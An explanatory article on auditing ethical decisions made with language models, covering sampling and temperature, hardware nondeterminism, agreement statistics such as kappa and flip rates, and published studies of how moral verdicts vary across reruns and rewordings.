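# Auditing Ethical Decisions Made with Language Models: Consistency, Traceability and Review

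## What would it mean to audit an ethical judgement made with a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Organisations use these models to draft letters and summarise files, and some also ask them for ethical judgements, such as whether a gift is acceptable, whether a complaint deserves an investigation, or whether an employee's outside job creates a conflict of interest.

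An audit examines how a decision was made and whether the organisation was entitled to rely on it, usually after the event and by someone who took no part in it. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) list the conditions for this kind of accountability: identifiable people who answer for the decision, a body that can question them, the possibility of consequences, and records that make actions and justifications traceable. A committee can meet all of these conditions. Using a language model makes the last one especially hard to meet, because the same question can produce a different answer an hour later, and because the model's stated reasons come from the same text-generating process as the answer.

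A hypothetical manufacturing company requires employees to disclose their outside interests, and its ethics office receives several hundred disclosures each year. The office submits each one to a language model with the same written instructions, which contain the company's conflict-of-interest policy, define the permitted verdicts, and request a verdict followed by a short explanation. The four verdicts are allow, allow with conditions, refuse, and refer, which sends the case to a human ethics officer. One purchasing officer discloses paid weekend work as a bookkeeper for a small firm that sells packaging to the company. The model returns "refuse" and two sentences about the supplier relationship. The purchasing officer appeals, and an internal auditor has to find out whether the refusal has a firmer basis than chance.

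### How a model arrives at a verdict

Language models process text as tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, defines these as atomic units of text, such as a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and adds it to the text before the next step. This random draw is called sampling. A run is one submission of a case, together with the output it returns. Sampling is the most obvious reason why two runs of the same case can produce different outputs.

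Temperature is the setting that controls how much the draw can stray from the likeliest token. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model has only two possible continuations in the purchasing officer's case, each treated as a single token: "refuse", with a probability of 0.70 at temperature 1, and "allow with conditions", with 0.30. About three runs in ten then give the milder verdict. At temperature 0.5, the same scores give probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16, and at 0.1 the odds in favour of "refuse" are nearly 4,800 to 1. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software always takes the top-scoring token. Changing the temperature doesn't alter the scores, so a low temperature hides how close the decision was from anyone who sees only the output.

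An office that wants repeatable verdicts cannot rely on setting the temperature to zero. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives a default of 1.0 in its developer documentation for earlier models and warns that results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0. This is largely because of how providers' servers carry out the arithmetic. Some newer models also no longer let customers choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, reports in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature a customer sends. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer posted an error message from a model that accepted only the default value of 1.

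Other settings have taken its place, and they too can change while the prompt stays the same. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes an "effort" parameter that governs how much the model reasons before it answers. A request that leaves this parameter out now runs at medium effort, whereas the previous model, Claude Opus 5, ran it at high. An ethics office could therefore change its procedure by upgrading the model, even if it kept its instructions exactly the same.

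The model receives the instructions and the disclosure as separate messages. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's text in every case, and here it holds the company's policy and the four outcomes. The disclosure is the user message. OpenAI reserves "system" for messages that it adds itself and uses "developer" for its customers' instructions, so on its platform the ethics office's system prompt is strictly a developer message. These labels determine which text should take precedence in a conflict. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules highest, followed by system, developer and user messages in that order, and gives quoted text no authority. If the purchasing officer writes "my manager has cleared this, so the answer is allow", the model should still give precedence to the office's policy. This needs to be tested, since OpenAI acknowledges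 that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification.

According to the same document, OpenAI may insert system messages that its customers do not know about, and it may withhold the chain of thought, the working text that some models write before the final answer. An auditor who has the ethics office's copy of its prompt may therefore not have everything that went into the verdict.

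### What "consistent and reviewable" runs together

An office that has to defend its use of a language model will probably say that the verdicts are "consistent and reviewable", a phrase that covers at least five properties. Evidence for one of these properties is weak evidence for the rest, and much confusion about whether a model's judgements are fit for audit comes from people treating proof of one property as proof of another.

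Repeatability is the narrowest requirement. It means that the same model, given the same prompt and the same case, gives the same verdict on every run. The wording of the explanation may vary, because the auditor mainly cares whether the purchasing officer gets "refuse" each time. The auditor asks whether the employee would have received the same answer if the office had run the case again that afternoon.

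Now suppose that the purchasing officer had written "I do the accounts" instead of "I keep the books", or had named the supplier in the last sentence instead of the first. The verdict should stay the same because the facts have not changed. This requirement is called robustness, and it applies to the office's instructions as much as to the disclosure. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) examine models that rule on whether another AI system behaved safely under a written policy. Their examples also apply here. Changing "must not" to "is prohibited from", or grouping a policy's exceptions at the front, does not change the policy's content and so should not change the verdicts.

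Weng and colleagues also test whether verdicts change when the substance of the policy changes. If the policy goes from covering "any violation" to covering only "clear and significant violations", verdicts should become more lenient. A model that ignored the policy altogether would pass the rewording test perfectly, but it would fail this one. Weng and colleagues also separate clear cases from ambiguous ones, on which informed people disagree. They accept that some changes of verdict on ambiguous cases may reflect real uncertainty, but they count it as a failure of measurement when the verdict on a clear case changes and only the wording is different. For the ethics office, the auditor therefore needs to know whether employees can get a different result by describing the same job in other words, and whether the verdicts follow the policy when it changes.

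Cross-model agreement means that a different model reaches the same judgement when the office gives it the identical prompt and case. This matters in practice because providers retire models and purchasing departments change suppliers. Comparing models also provides evidence about the basis of a judgement. If another model allows what the first refuses, the refusal did not follow from the policy and the facts alone, and something particular to the first model contributed to it. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models trained on much the same text may share a mistake.

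Ojewale and colleagues define traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artefacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, with links back to design choices, data and responsible parties. For the purchasing officer's refusal, the auditor would want to know which version of the prompt was live that day, which model answered, who approved the arrangement, and whether a person looked at the output before the letter went out. Traceability is independent of whether the verdict was stable. An office could keep complete records of a verdict that might change if the model were run again. A model could also refuse the bookkeeping job on every run while nobody in the company can say which edition of the policy it was applying.

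An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that determined the verdict. The model's two-sentence explanation mentions the supplier relationship, but perhaps the model would have refused any outside work by anyone in purchasing, whatever the outside firm sold. The explanation would then be plausible and relevant to the policy, but wrong about why the model refused. The auditor can test this by removing the supplier link from the disclosure, leaving the rest unchanged, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) put everyday moral dilemmas to several models and caution, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, that explanations may be rationalisations fitted to a verdict rather than causes of it. The ethics office has made this problem worse by asking for the verdict first. The visible explanation therefore comes too late to have influenced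 the verdict, although any earlier reasoning in text that the office does not see could have done so.

None of the five properties guarantees soundness, which is presumably what the purchasing officer cares about most: whether refusing was right, or at least defensible under the policy. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) makes this point about models that grade other models' answers by choosing the better of two. It describes agreement between repeated runs as necessary but not sufficient for a good judge, and gives the example of a judge that always favours whichever answer comes first. Such a judge agrees with itself perfectly, but its verdicts are worthless. Similarly, a model that allowed every disclosure would give the same answer on every run and under any rewording, and could come with flawless logs and an honest explanation, without its decisions being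 sound. Rerunning a model also can't establish what soundness consists in, or how consistent human ethics officers are when they face the same files.

### One decision, or the whole procedure

The appeal concerns one refusal. The auditor could examine only that refusal, or the procedure that produces all refusals, and the two audits need different evidence.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented cases. In the first, a bank's customer follows a chatbot's advice about a mortgage, and an underwriter later finds the recommended product unsuitable. The bank must establish which version of the model served that customer, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who had approved them. In the second, staff in a hospital system notice a cluster of delayed follow-ups among patients whose doctors had drafted their notes with an AI assistant. The hospital needs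 to know how the settings changed over time and how often doctors accepted the assistant's draft with little editing, because reconstructing one visit will not explain the cluster.

To audit the single refusal, the auditor first needs traceability, because without it the auditor does not know what to examine. Repeatability, robustness and cross-model agreement describe a set of runs rather than one output, but the auditor can produce such a set by submitting the bookkeeping case fifteen more times. Fifteen refusals would show that the employee's result was not an unlucky draw, while nine refusals and six conditional approvals would show that the outcome depended heavily on which run the office kept. A rerun in October tests the model as the provider serves it in October, so it bears on a decision made in March only if the office used a model snapshot (a dated version that the provider promises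 not to change) and kept the same settings.

An audit of the procedure should start from a sample of all disclosures, not from the appeals. Employees hardly ever appeal against an "allow", so an office that waits for complaints will find out where it was too strict but not which conflicts of interest it wrongly allowed. The audit also has to cover more than the model. Ojewale and colleagues use Mökander and co-authors' distinction between audits of governance, of the model and of the application. In the ethics office, a governance audit would cover who approved the prompt and on what evidence, a model audit what is known about the model's behaviour in general, and an application audit what this prompt does with this company's cases. A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at another. For example, a provider's published test scores come from other prompts and other cases,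 so they cannot replace an audit of the application.

An audit of the procedure and an audit of a single decision can't replace each other, because a sound procedure will still produce some bad decisions and a poor one will get many cases right. The purchasing officer is owed an answer about the refusal even if the procedure performs well overall.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose the auditor runs each of 100 past disclosures through the model twice, changing nothing, and gets the same verdict both times on 90 of them. Percentage agreement is then 90 per cent. This measure is easy to understand because it means that ten employees in a hundred would have received a different answer from the second run.

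Percentage agreement flatters a procedure in which one verdict dominates. If nearly every disclosure is harmless and the model nearly always allows, two runs will agree most of the time even if the model distributes its few other verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, given how often each run uses each verdict. Norman and colleagues give the standard formula:

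$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

To simplify the arithmetic, we can combine the three verdicts other than "allow" into one category and assume that each run allows 80 of the 100 disclosures.

| | Second run: allow | Second run: any other verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: allow | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| First run: any other verdict | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Two independent runs with these totals would both allow a case with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and both withhold "allow" with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. Expected agreement is therefore 0.68, and κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. The expected disagreement by chance is 32 percentage points, and the observed disagreement is 22 points lower. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

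A κ of 0.69 counts as "substantial" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale, which medical researchers often use and which applies that label to values from 0.61 to 0.80. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic paper that uses the scale to assess agreement between observers, describes its categories as arbitrary. They were also not designed for judgements about employees' second jobs. An auditor should report the κ, the raw agreement of 90 per cent and the table, and leave the office to debate whether ten changed outcomes in a hundred are tolerable.

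Kappa can be low even when two runs agree on most cases, if the decisions are heavily skewed towards one answer. Suppose that each run allows 97 disclosures and refuses three, but the refusals fall on different employees. The runs agree on 94 cases. Expected agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418, so κ is about −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Both numbers are correct, because the runs agree on nearly all the employees but never on whom to refuse. In health research, *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* attributes its own combinations of high percentage agreement and low kappa to the same kind of skew. If a model allows every case on both runs, expected agreement is 1 and κ is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

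Kappa depends on the choice of categories too. If the 20 remaining verdicts in each run had been ten conditional approvals, five refusals and five referrals, and the runs had still agreed on 90 cases, expected agreement would fall to 0.655 and κ would rise to 0.71. Plain kappa also gives the same weight to a change from "allow" to "allow with conditions" as to a change from "allow" to "refuse". Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient, can take the order of categories into account and compare more than two runs or models at once.

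Kappa describes a whole batch of cases. For one contested case the auditor wants to know how widely the model's verdicts scatter, and normalised entropy measures that. van Nuenen and Sachdeva run a case 15 times, sort the outputs into $K = 5$ verdict categories, and compute

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of runs that gave verdict $k$, and a category with no runs contributes nothing. The result is 0 when all 15 runs agree and 1 when they spread evenly over all five categories. The ethics office would also have five if it counted, beside its four verdicts, a reply from which no verdict can be extracted. Let the bookkeeping case come back as "refuse" 12 times and "allow with conditions" three times. With natural logarithms, −(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) = 0.500, and dividing by log 5 = 1.609 gives about 0.31.

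The entropy scale is misleading if read as a percentage of disorder. A split of eight to seven, the most even split between two verdicts that 15 runs allow, scores only 0.43 because three of the five categories are empty. Dividing by log 4 instead of log 5 raises the score for the 12-to-3 split to 0.36 with no change in the model's behaviour. Entropy values from studies with different numbers of possible verdicts are therefore not directly comparable, and the plain count, here 12 to 3, should always be reported with the entropy.

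### Flip rate and noise floor

An auditor can measure robustness with the flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from a reference verdict after a specified change to the case, such as rewording the disclosure. The reference is usually the majority verdict over several runs of the original case; van Nuenen and Sachdeva use three runs and drop the cases on which all three differ. If the auditor rewords 100 disclosures and 12 verdicts differ from the reference, the flip rate is 12 per cent.

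That figure is nearly uninformative on its own, because the model does not always repeat itself and some of the 12 verdicts might have changed anyway. The noise floor is the flip rate that the auditor finds when the same cases are rerun unaltered. A flip rate of 12 per cent is strong evidence that wording matters if the noise floor is 1 per cent, but if the noise floor is 11 per cent, the rewording had almost no effect and the office's problem is repeatability. Weng and colleagues correct for this in their main measure, the excess flip rate, which is the flip rate minus what they call jitter. Terms vary in this literature, so readers have to check how each paper uses them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), for example, uses "flip rate" to mean the noise floor.

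The floor depends on how one counts. Suppose the auditor runs 100 unaltered disclosures three times each, and the three verdicts match on 85 of them and split two to one on the other 15. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva count the cases without complete agreement, which gives 15 per cent. Weng and colleagues compare the runs in pairs. Each split case has two mismatched pairs out of three, so the floor is 30 pairs in 300, or 10 per cent. Comparing each run with the majority would give 15 odd runs in 300, or 5 per cent. The same 12 per cent for rewording would look like no effect against the first floor, a slight effect against the second, and more than double the background against the third. The safest approach is to run each unaltered case a fourth time, compare that run with the reference, and set the result beside the reworded run's, so that both are measured in the same way.

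Sample size limits what even a well-matched comparison can establish. If 12 of 100 cases flip, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 20 per cent, and the floor is also uncertain. Weng and colleagues decided in advance to treat an excess as practically significant only if it was at least five percentage points. An ethics office could choose another threshold, but it should do so before it sees the results.

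The audit should also look at which verdicts flip. van Nuenen and Sachdeva distinguish flips that reverse whether the narrator of a dilemma is to blame from flips that only redistribute blame. In the ethics office, the equivalent of a reversal is a flip that changes whether the employee may keep the outside job. Twelve moves between "allow" and "allow with conditions" produce the same flip rate as twelve moves between "allow" and "refuse", but only the second kind determines whether someone has to give up their work.

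## Does the same prompt give the same verdict when it is run again?

The same prompt probably gives the same verdict in most clear cases, but an office that buys its model from a hosted service can't count on it. The random draw can change the verdict, and so can the arithmetic behind the scores, even after the office has removed the randomness.

### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

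Software generates random numbers from a starting number called the seed. In principle, an office could fix the seed and get the same draws on every run, but the draws also depend on the tokens' probabilities, which can differ slightly between runs because of rounding.

Computers store a language model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and starts from 1,230. Adding 4 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing either. If the computer adds the two 4s together first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. The order of addition can therefore change the total. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A language model carries out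 an enormous number of such sums for every token.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of the additions changes mainly because the number of requests a server is handling changes. A server processes several customers' requests together as a batch, and its software divides up the sums in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The purchasing officer's disclosure might share a batch with forty other requests at a busy hour and with two at a quiet one. No information passes between the requests, but the sums may run in a different order, and the ethics office can neither see nor control this. A common explanation is that graphics processors do many additions at once, in whatever order their cores finish, but the lab found this mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one processor, gave exactly the same result each time.

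Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, describe other causes of variation between runs. A server may process a long prompt in pieces of varying size, or reuse stored work from an earlier request that began with the same text. This reuse is likely to affect the ethics office, because all its requests begin with the same system prompt.

These discrepancies are tiny and usually have no effect. At temperature zero, a rounding difference matters only if the two leading tokens have almost the same probability. When "refuse" has a probability of 0.70 and "allow with conditions" 0.30, the gap between their raw scores (logits) is 0.85, and rounding is unlikely to close it. At 0.501 and 0.499, the gap is only 0.004, and rounding might close it. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, a single changed token can change the rest of the output.

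In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time, then repeated them on a server that batched them as they arrived. The two outputs for each request typically matched for the first few hundred tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first mismatch, most pairs diverged again almost immediately.

When a model gives its verdict first, with no hidden reasoning before it, only a near-tie at the verdict itself can change the outcome. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, the text could diverge at any of them, so a rounding error early in the reasoning can affect the verdict. This doesn't necessarily make its verdicts less repeatable overall, since different chains of reasoning can reach the same conclusion.

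### Temperature zero, and models without a temperature

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but leaves the rounding, which explains Anthropic's warning about that setting. The remaining variation can affect the answers as well as the wording. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) configured five hosted models to be deterministic and gave them eight tasks ten times each. The tasks were not moral ones, but accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent between runs, which means that some of the answers changed.

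The models without a temperature setting include reasoning models, which write out working text before they answer. NYU's guide *Effect of Temperature* advises users of such models to adjust the thinking budget instead. According to OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 also no longer has two related settings that restrict the draw to the more likely tokens. Developers probably removed these settings because they tune the models to reason under particular sampling settings, and because always taking the top token over a long stretch of working text can leave a model stuck repeating itself. For an office that wants repeatable verdicts, the thinking budget is no substitute for a temperature setting, because it controls how much the model reasons and leaves the random draw in place.

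### What exact repetition costs

Software can avoid the rounding problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which engineers call batch invariance. Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens in each answer. Ordinary software produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

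The deterministic software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 55 with the first deterministic version. Improving one component reduced that to 42. The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presented a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models on a server. A similar program, vLLM, now has one too.

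Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode cut throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, by 24 to 36 per cent. The loss was larger when only some customers wanted determinism. When one of eleven requests in progress required it, the server fell from 931 tokens per second to 415, because the whole batch had to use the slower method. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then uses a fixed order of addition to recheck only the requests that need determinism. If a token fails the check, the software goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed a correction. *CoRun* (2026) describes a method that keeps the fast software and controls the shape of the batches it receives. It reports throughput 15 to 324 per cent higher than with batch-invariant software.

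Even a deterministic mode does not always give identical results. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, in two configurations each, by comparing the models' raw scores bit by bit. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched in every test. With Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test. In one vLLM configuration, only 193 of 296 pairs of scores stayed identical when the batch changed. Qin and colleagues' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons, though it ran more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes. A mismatch in the last bit of a score rarely changes a token, let alone a verdict, so little can be inferred from these results about how often an employee would get a different answer. But they are a reason for an auditor to ask which model and which server conditions a claim of determinism covers.

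Hosted services don't appear to sell exact repetition. Gond and colleagues describe it as largely confined to debugging and verification. tianpan.co's *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* (2026), a post on an engineer's blog, claims that no hosted provider sells it. Another post on tianpan.co (2026) describes a team that spent three days looking for a fault in its tests before noticing that the provider promised only "best-effort determinism" for a fixed seed. A blog is weak evidence, but the claim is consistent with Anthropic's warning. An ethics office that needs exact replays would probably have to run an open-weight model on machines it controls.

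### Repeated runs on moral questions

Moral questions might produce more near-ties than questions about a physicist's birthplace. The most recent evidence comes from medicine. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) described two patients who needed the same scarce treatment, one of whom had a habit such as smoking or heavy drinking. They asked 12 models how responsible that patient was for the habit, the illness and missing out on treatment. They tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 configurations, and ran each one ten times per condition at temperature 1.

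They measured consistency by modal-response frequency, the share of a model's runs that gave its most common answer. The median across configurations ranged from 63 to 84 per cent, depending on the question. On the five-point scale, models were most consistent on whether the patient was responsible for the habit (84 per cent) and less consistent on responsibility for being denied treatment (68 per cent). Roughly one run in six departs from the usual answer at 84 per cent, and more than one in three at 63 per cent, where two runs of the same case would agree at most 53 per cent of the time.

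Hosseini and colleagues compare these figures with chance levels of 20 per cent on the five-point scale and 14 per cent on the seven-point scale. Those levels are too low for ten runs, because even random answers will usually include one that comes up more often than the others. If a model picked points at random, its most common answer would make up an average of about 38 per cent of ten runs on the five-point scale and 32 per cent on the seven-point scale. The models are still much more consistent than that.

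Many of the changes would not matter to an office that only needs a verdict, because a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" lowers the modal frequency without changing the decision. When the models had to allocate the treatment, most configurations selected random allocation in nearly every response, so their reruns must have agreed almost completely. On everyday dilemmas with a handful of possible verdicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a noise floor of 4 to 13 per cent.

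The runs were also not exact repeats, because each session put a series of scenarios to the model in one conversation, and a different early answer changed the context for later ones. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation, average scores shifted by 0.44 points on the five-point scale. The ethics office should start a new conversation for every disclosure, because otherwise one employee's case could affect the next.

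Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) measured test-retest reliability directly in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*. They gave six models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked them to rate each from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". They repeated the exercise five times within five hours. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. But the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that reflects differences between the cases rather than noise between rounds, was lower, ranging from 0.51 to 0.77.

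The two measures differ because alpha describes the average of all five rounds, while this form of the intraclass correlation describes a single round. If $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation and $k$ the number of rounds, then

$$\alpha = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For Gemini 2.0 Flash, a correlation of 0.505 over five rounds gives an alpha of 0.84, which matches the published figure. The correlation is the relevant figure for an office that runs each disclosure once, because the alpha would apply only if the office averaged five runs.

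Reliability was lowest for some of the descriptions of disloyalty, perhaps the kind of wrongdoing closest to a conflict of interest. The intraclass correlation for these ranged from 0.57 for Claude to 0.05 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's figure could be this low even if its ratings did not vary widely, because the coefficient falls when all the cases receive similar ratings, much as kappa falls when one verdict dominates, and the models generally rated disloyalty mildly.

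The design also limits what the study can show about reruns. Oliver and colleagues changed the order of the descriptions between rounds, which may have caused some of the noise. They report a temperature of zero but typed the prompts into public chat windows, which don't normally offer that setting. They also told the models that the answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, which could have made the ratings steadier than an ordinary prompt would.

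Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated an experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In one prompt, he asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no. A second prompt concerned the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge. He sent each prompt 1,000 times to each of four OpenAI models, with the default settings.

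GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever in 30.3 per cent of runs. The other responses were "no", refusals or discussions without a clear answer. In another 100 runs nine days later, with the same prompt and the same dated snapshot, the share fell to 14 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for those 100 runs extends only to about 22 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Pfeffer and colleagues had earlier recorded 41.5 per cent with the same snapshot and prompt.

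The answers were stable within each session, so fifteen reruns in one afternoon would have misled an auditor about the following week's answers. Himmelreich suspects a change to OpenAI's safety filters, which operate outside the model, but he can't rule out other changes to the service. He had not saved the `system_fingerprint`, a code that OpenAI returns with each response to identify the configuration that produced it. Even when a snapshot fixes the model, the provider can change the system around it. An audit therefore needs reruns on different days as well as any comparison between model versions.

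GPT-4o's answers are unusually consistent. It almost always said no to pushing someone off the bridge. GPT-4o-mini said yes to pulling the lever in 99 per cent of the first 1,000 runs and in all 100 of the later ones. Repeatability depends on both the model and the case, so an ethics office can't apply a figure from either dilemma to its disclosures.

### What a replay can prove

Two outputs can differ in wording but give the same verdict. The eight answers that placed Feynman's birth in New York City did not contradict the 992 that named Queens, because Queens is part of New York City. An auditor who compared whole texts would count 80 different answers and greatly overstate the instability. The auditor should instead extract the verdict from every output by the same rule and compare those.

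The opposite mistake, treating a repeatable output as a stable verdict, is more serious. Suppose the ethics office runs its own model with a fixed seed and fully deterministic software. The purchasing officer's case again has a 0.70 chance of "refuse" and a 0.30 chance of "allow with conditions", and the seed happens to produce "allow with conditions". All fifteen replays will return that verdict, although about seven in ten other seeds would have produced a refusal. The replays are evidence that the recorded prompt, model and seed produced the recorded output, but the auditor has to vary the seed to find out whether the employee was lucky. A majority vote over several runs also requires different seeds, because fifteen runs with the same seed provide only one independent sample.

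A guarantee of determinism also covers only the exact prompt, so it no longer applies if the employee adds a comma. Qin and colleagues define determinism as identical scores from the same prompt and the same starting state of the random draw. They point out that a system could meet this definition while computing the wrong scores.

Himmelreich shows how much a model's verdict can depend on the wording of the prompt. In his second session, he tried three variants of the trolley prompt, with 100 runs for each model. One reversed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", one described the dilemma instead of naming it, and one asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model said yes.

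| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Reversed order | 14 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
| Dilemma described | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| "Morally permissible" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

As the wording changed, GPT-4o went from mostly avoiding the question to giving almost the same answer every time. Himmelreich treats the prompts as equivalent, which is debatable for the last one, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. That objection doesn't apply to the version that only described the dilemma, where GPT-4o said yes every time. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, varied much less on this dilemma, but their answers to the footbridge dilemma also changed considerably with the wording.

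GPT-4o-mini looks almost as steady as the reasoning models in the table, but it still answered "Yes" when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No" in the prompt. An auditor who reran only the original prompt would have missed this and recorded perfect repeatability.

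## Does the verdict survive a rewording of the case?

Models usually keep their verdict when someone adds a remark about the weather to a case. They change it much more often when the narration changes from "I" to "she", or the question from "should" to "should not". Himmelreich's trolley results came from rewording the question in a couple of famous dilemmas. Measuring the effect of wording more generally requires many cases and edits that don't change the moral facts. Such edits are surprisingly hard to write.

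### Eleven edits to 2,939 dilemmas

In a March 2026 study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged each post by blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or by asking for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote 11 altered versions of each post. The four models also judged these, producing 129,156 more verdicts, about one per model for each altered version.

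Three of the edits were superficial, removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one. Two changed the point of view. One of these removed the forum's slang but kept the first person, and the other retold the story about "the main person". The other six added persuasion cues, such as "I feel like I messed up here" or "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". Two people checked 100 edited posts, and both judged that every one preserved the core conflict.

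The table shows the percentage of verdicts that flipped. The last column is an estimate derived from the published noise floor.

| Model | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Published noise floor | Comparable floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 | 1.3–2.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 | 2.1–4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 4.5–8.9 |
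| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 3.3–6.5 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 | 2.8–5.5 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the surface flips as noise, because 7.5 per cent lies within the 4 to 13 per cent range of the models' floors. That comparison is too generous to the models, because their floor counts any mismatch among three runs, which inflates it relative to the flip rate. Suppose a post wavers between two verdicts, and $p$ is the share of runs that give the rarer one. Three runs fail to match with probability $3p(1-p)$, and a fourth run differs from their majority with probability

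$$p + p^2(3-2p)(1-2p)$$

At $p = 0.1$ these come to 27 and 12 per cent. For any $p$ up to one half, the fourth-run figure is between one third and two thirds of the three-run figure, which gives the ranges in the last column. Judged against those ranges, surface edits have a small but real effect on every model except DeepSeek V3, whose 8.2 per cent could still be noise.

Some of those changes in verdict may be justified. In one published example, the post was about body image, and the deleted sentence gave the narrator's height, age and weight. At least three of the four models changed their verdict.

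The 24.3 per cent flip rate for changes of point of view is far above any version of the floor, but the instructions and labels changed along with the narrator's voice. The instructions for the original posts named the forum and offered its labels, such as "You're the Asshole", while those for the point-of-view versions left out the forum and offered neutral labels, such as "At_Fault". Someone can be at fault in a quarrel without being an asshole, so a model could give a different answer while judging the story the same way. The first-person versions flipped 21.3 per cent of verdicts although the narrator still said "I", and the third-person versions flipped 27.3 per cent. The new labels and instructions may therefore account for much of the effect, especially as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's separate experiment on prompt layout flipped more than a fifth of verdicts without changing the story.

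An ethics office could easily make the same double change. If it submitted summaries by the personnel department instead of employees' own letters, it would probably adapt its prompt to match. It should test the two changes separately before making either.

Of all the flips, 58 per cent reversed the verdict on whether the narrator was to blame, and the rest only redistributed blame. Reversals made up 28 per cent of GPT-4.1's flips but 78 per cent of Qwen2.5's, so the same flip rate would harm employees far more often under Qwen2.5.

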